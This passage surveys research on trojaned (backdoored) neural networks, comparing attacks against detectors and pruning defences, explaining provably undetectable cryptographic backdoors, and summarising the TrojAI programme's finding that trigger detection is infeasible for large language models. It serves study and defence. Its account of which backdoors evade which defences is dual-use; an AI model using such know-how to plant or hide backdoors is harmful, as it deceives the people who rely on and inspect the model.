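
### The same conditions for every attack

Pang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by running eight attacks against 12 defences, mostly on CIFAR-10, with ten trojaned networks per attack. The table shows five of these attacks. One is TrojanNet, the small network that Tang and colleagues attached to a larger one. Another, Input-Model Co-optimization, adjusts the trigger and the network together.

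| Attack | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | ABS, anomaly index | Triggered pictures STRIP caught | Attack success before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 3.08 | 3.02 | 7% | 93.3% → 10.4% |
| NDSS 2018 | 2.69 | 4.16 | 13% | 99.9% → 13.4% |
| Latent backdoor | 2.12 | 2.88 | 91% | 100% → 72.4% |
| TrojanNet | 0.04 | not applicable | 10% | 100% → 0% |
| Co-optimization | 1.66 | 3.15 | 99% | 100% → 73.1% |

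The claims for ABS were the best supported, with an average index above 2 for all seven attacks it could examine. Neural Cleanse also detected the *BadNets* and NDSS trojans, but it barely passed the threshold for the latent backdoor and missed co-optimization. But it was often better than ABS at locating the trigger. Two other detectors that inspect a trained network, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, stayed below 2 for every attack.

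STRIP did surprisingly badly. Pang and colleagues set it to raise false alarms on 5% of clean pictures, and it caught only 7% of *BadNets* triggers, which is hardly better than choosing pictures at random. It worked well only against the latent backdoor and co-optimization, whose triggers are strong enough to survive blending. These are also the two attacks in the table that fine-pruning handled worst, so the two defences might complement each other.

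Fine-pruning reduced the success rates of the *BadNets* and NDSS attacks almost to the 10% expected by chance and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This is better evidence for using fine-pruning against the NDSS trojan than the original speech test was, although Pang and colleagues' version of that attack did not use stand-in data. Adversarial retraining, which trains the network to resist small changes to its inputs, reduced every attack's success rate to about chance. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which few users would accept.

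The detectors that search a finished network failed to find TrojanNet or could not run on it, because the attack leaves the original network intact and adds a separate module. But slight changes to the input or the network usually destroyed the trojan, since the module has to recognise its pattern precisely.

Attackers who know which defence they face can often adapt to it, as Pang and colleagues found for all four defences they tested against such attackers.

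### Trojans that don't fit the assumptions

PoTrojan activates on one exact picture. Neural Cleanse and ABS look for a pattern that sends pictures in general to one class, and PoTrojan has no such pattern. STRIP would blend the trigger picture with others, but the blends would no longer match the stored sum, so the trojan would not activate and the blends would look normal.

Pruning seems more promising. PoTrojan's final trigger neuron outputs zero for every clean picture, so a user who pruned the right layer would remove it early. But its inventors assumed that the customer receives compiled code or a chip, which the customer cannot prune. The model-reuse attack of Yujie Ji and colleagues also responds to one chosen input, but it alters existing weights instead of adding neurons, so there is no obvious neuron to prune.

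The latent backdoor has no target class until the user trains a new classifier, so the user has to repeat the scan after that training. With the programmable trojan, every class can be a target. If a small patch exists for every class, all the masks will be small and none will look abnormal. TrojanNet can also have a trigger for every class.

SIN2 runs a program instead of forcing a wrong label, and none of these defences checks for that. They also miss bit flips and altered circuits, because the network the buyer inspects may be clean. Retraining cannot remove an architectural trojan.

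### Mathematical limits on detection

Even much better search methods may not find some trojans. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), Guo, Wu and Weinberger hid a second network in the weights of an ordinary one. The two networks use the same weights in different orders, and a secret key determines the hidden network's order. A defender without the key would have to find a rearrangement of the weights that performs some other task well, and even 1,000 weights can be arranged in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways.

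Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a rearrangement exists is NP-hard. So no efficient method can solve every case, assuming that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. A particular hidden network could still be easy to find. The attacker also needs software on the victim's computer to rearrange the weights, and that software may be easier to spot than the network.

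Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used cryptography to obtain stronger guarantees in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first construction adds a digital signature check to any classifier. An attacker with the secret key slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the attacker's answer. If nobody can forge signatures, nobody without the key can find an input on which the trojaned classifier differs from the original. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It hides the trojan from someone who can only query the classifier, but someone who reads the code can see the signature check.

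Their second construction hides the trojan even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It works for random Fourier features, a simple kind of model whose maker draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only what follows. A dishonest maker instead draws those weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart means solving the continuous learning with errors problem. This is believed to be hard because an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems concern lattices in general, so an attack that exploits the special structure of the lattices in some practical encryption systems would not be enough to break the construction.

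A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that another statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is computationally hard. Neither result applies directly to a deep network whose layers have all been trained. But if the assumptions are correct, the results rule out a general method that could certify any model as free of trojans.

### What TrojAI found

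The largest practical test of detectors came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. It began in 2020, and NIST hosted its public leaderboard. Teams received trained models without the training data and had to identify which contained trojans. A second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI and the task of removing trojans.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, identifies two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has a reference set for comparison. In large models, the trojan's effect on the weights is too small to detect. Trigger inversion, the method behind Neural Cleanse and ABS, reconstructs the trigger. It takes far more computation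 but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

A detector that worked on pictures often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind of model. The programme also found many cases like the deer antlers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without having planted it, so a detector that flags one has found a weakness, but this does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

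Removing trojans remains an unsolved problem. The methods in the programme could weaken a trojan, but a defender could not be certain of having removed all of it. Early papers reported near-zero attack success rates after removal, but these rates usually describe one known trigger and may make removal look more complete than it was.

Trigger inversion is much harder for language models because gradient descent relies on small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation from Purdue University, describes a workaround that converts the model into an equivalent form that accepts mixtures of words, then searches for a probability distribution that shows which words are likely to be in the trigger.

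Even so, the number of possible triggers grows very quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers of five tokens. A chatbot also has no short list of classes to compare, so the defender may not know what a successful trigger would look like. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed words to reconstruct. They recommend that organisations check where their data and models come from, filter inputs, and monitor models in use, because no single safeguard is sufficient.
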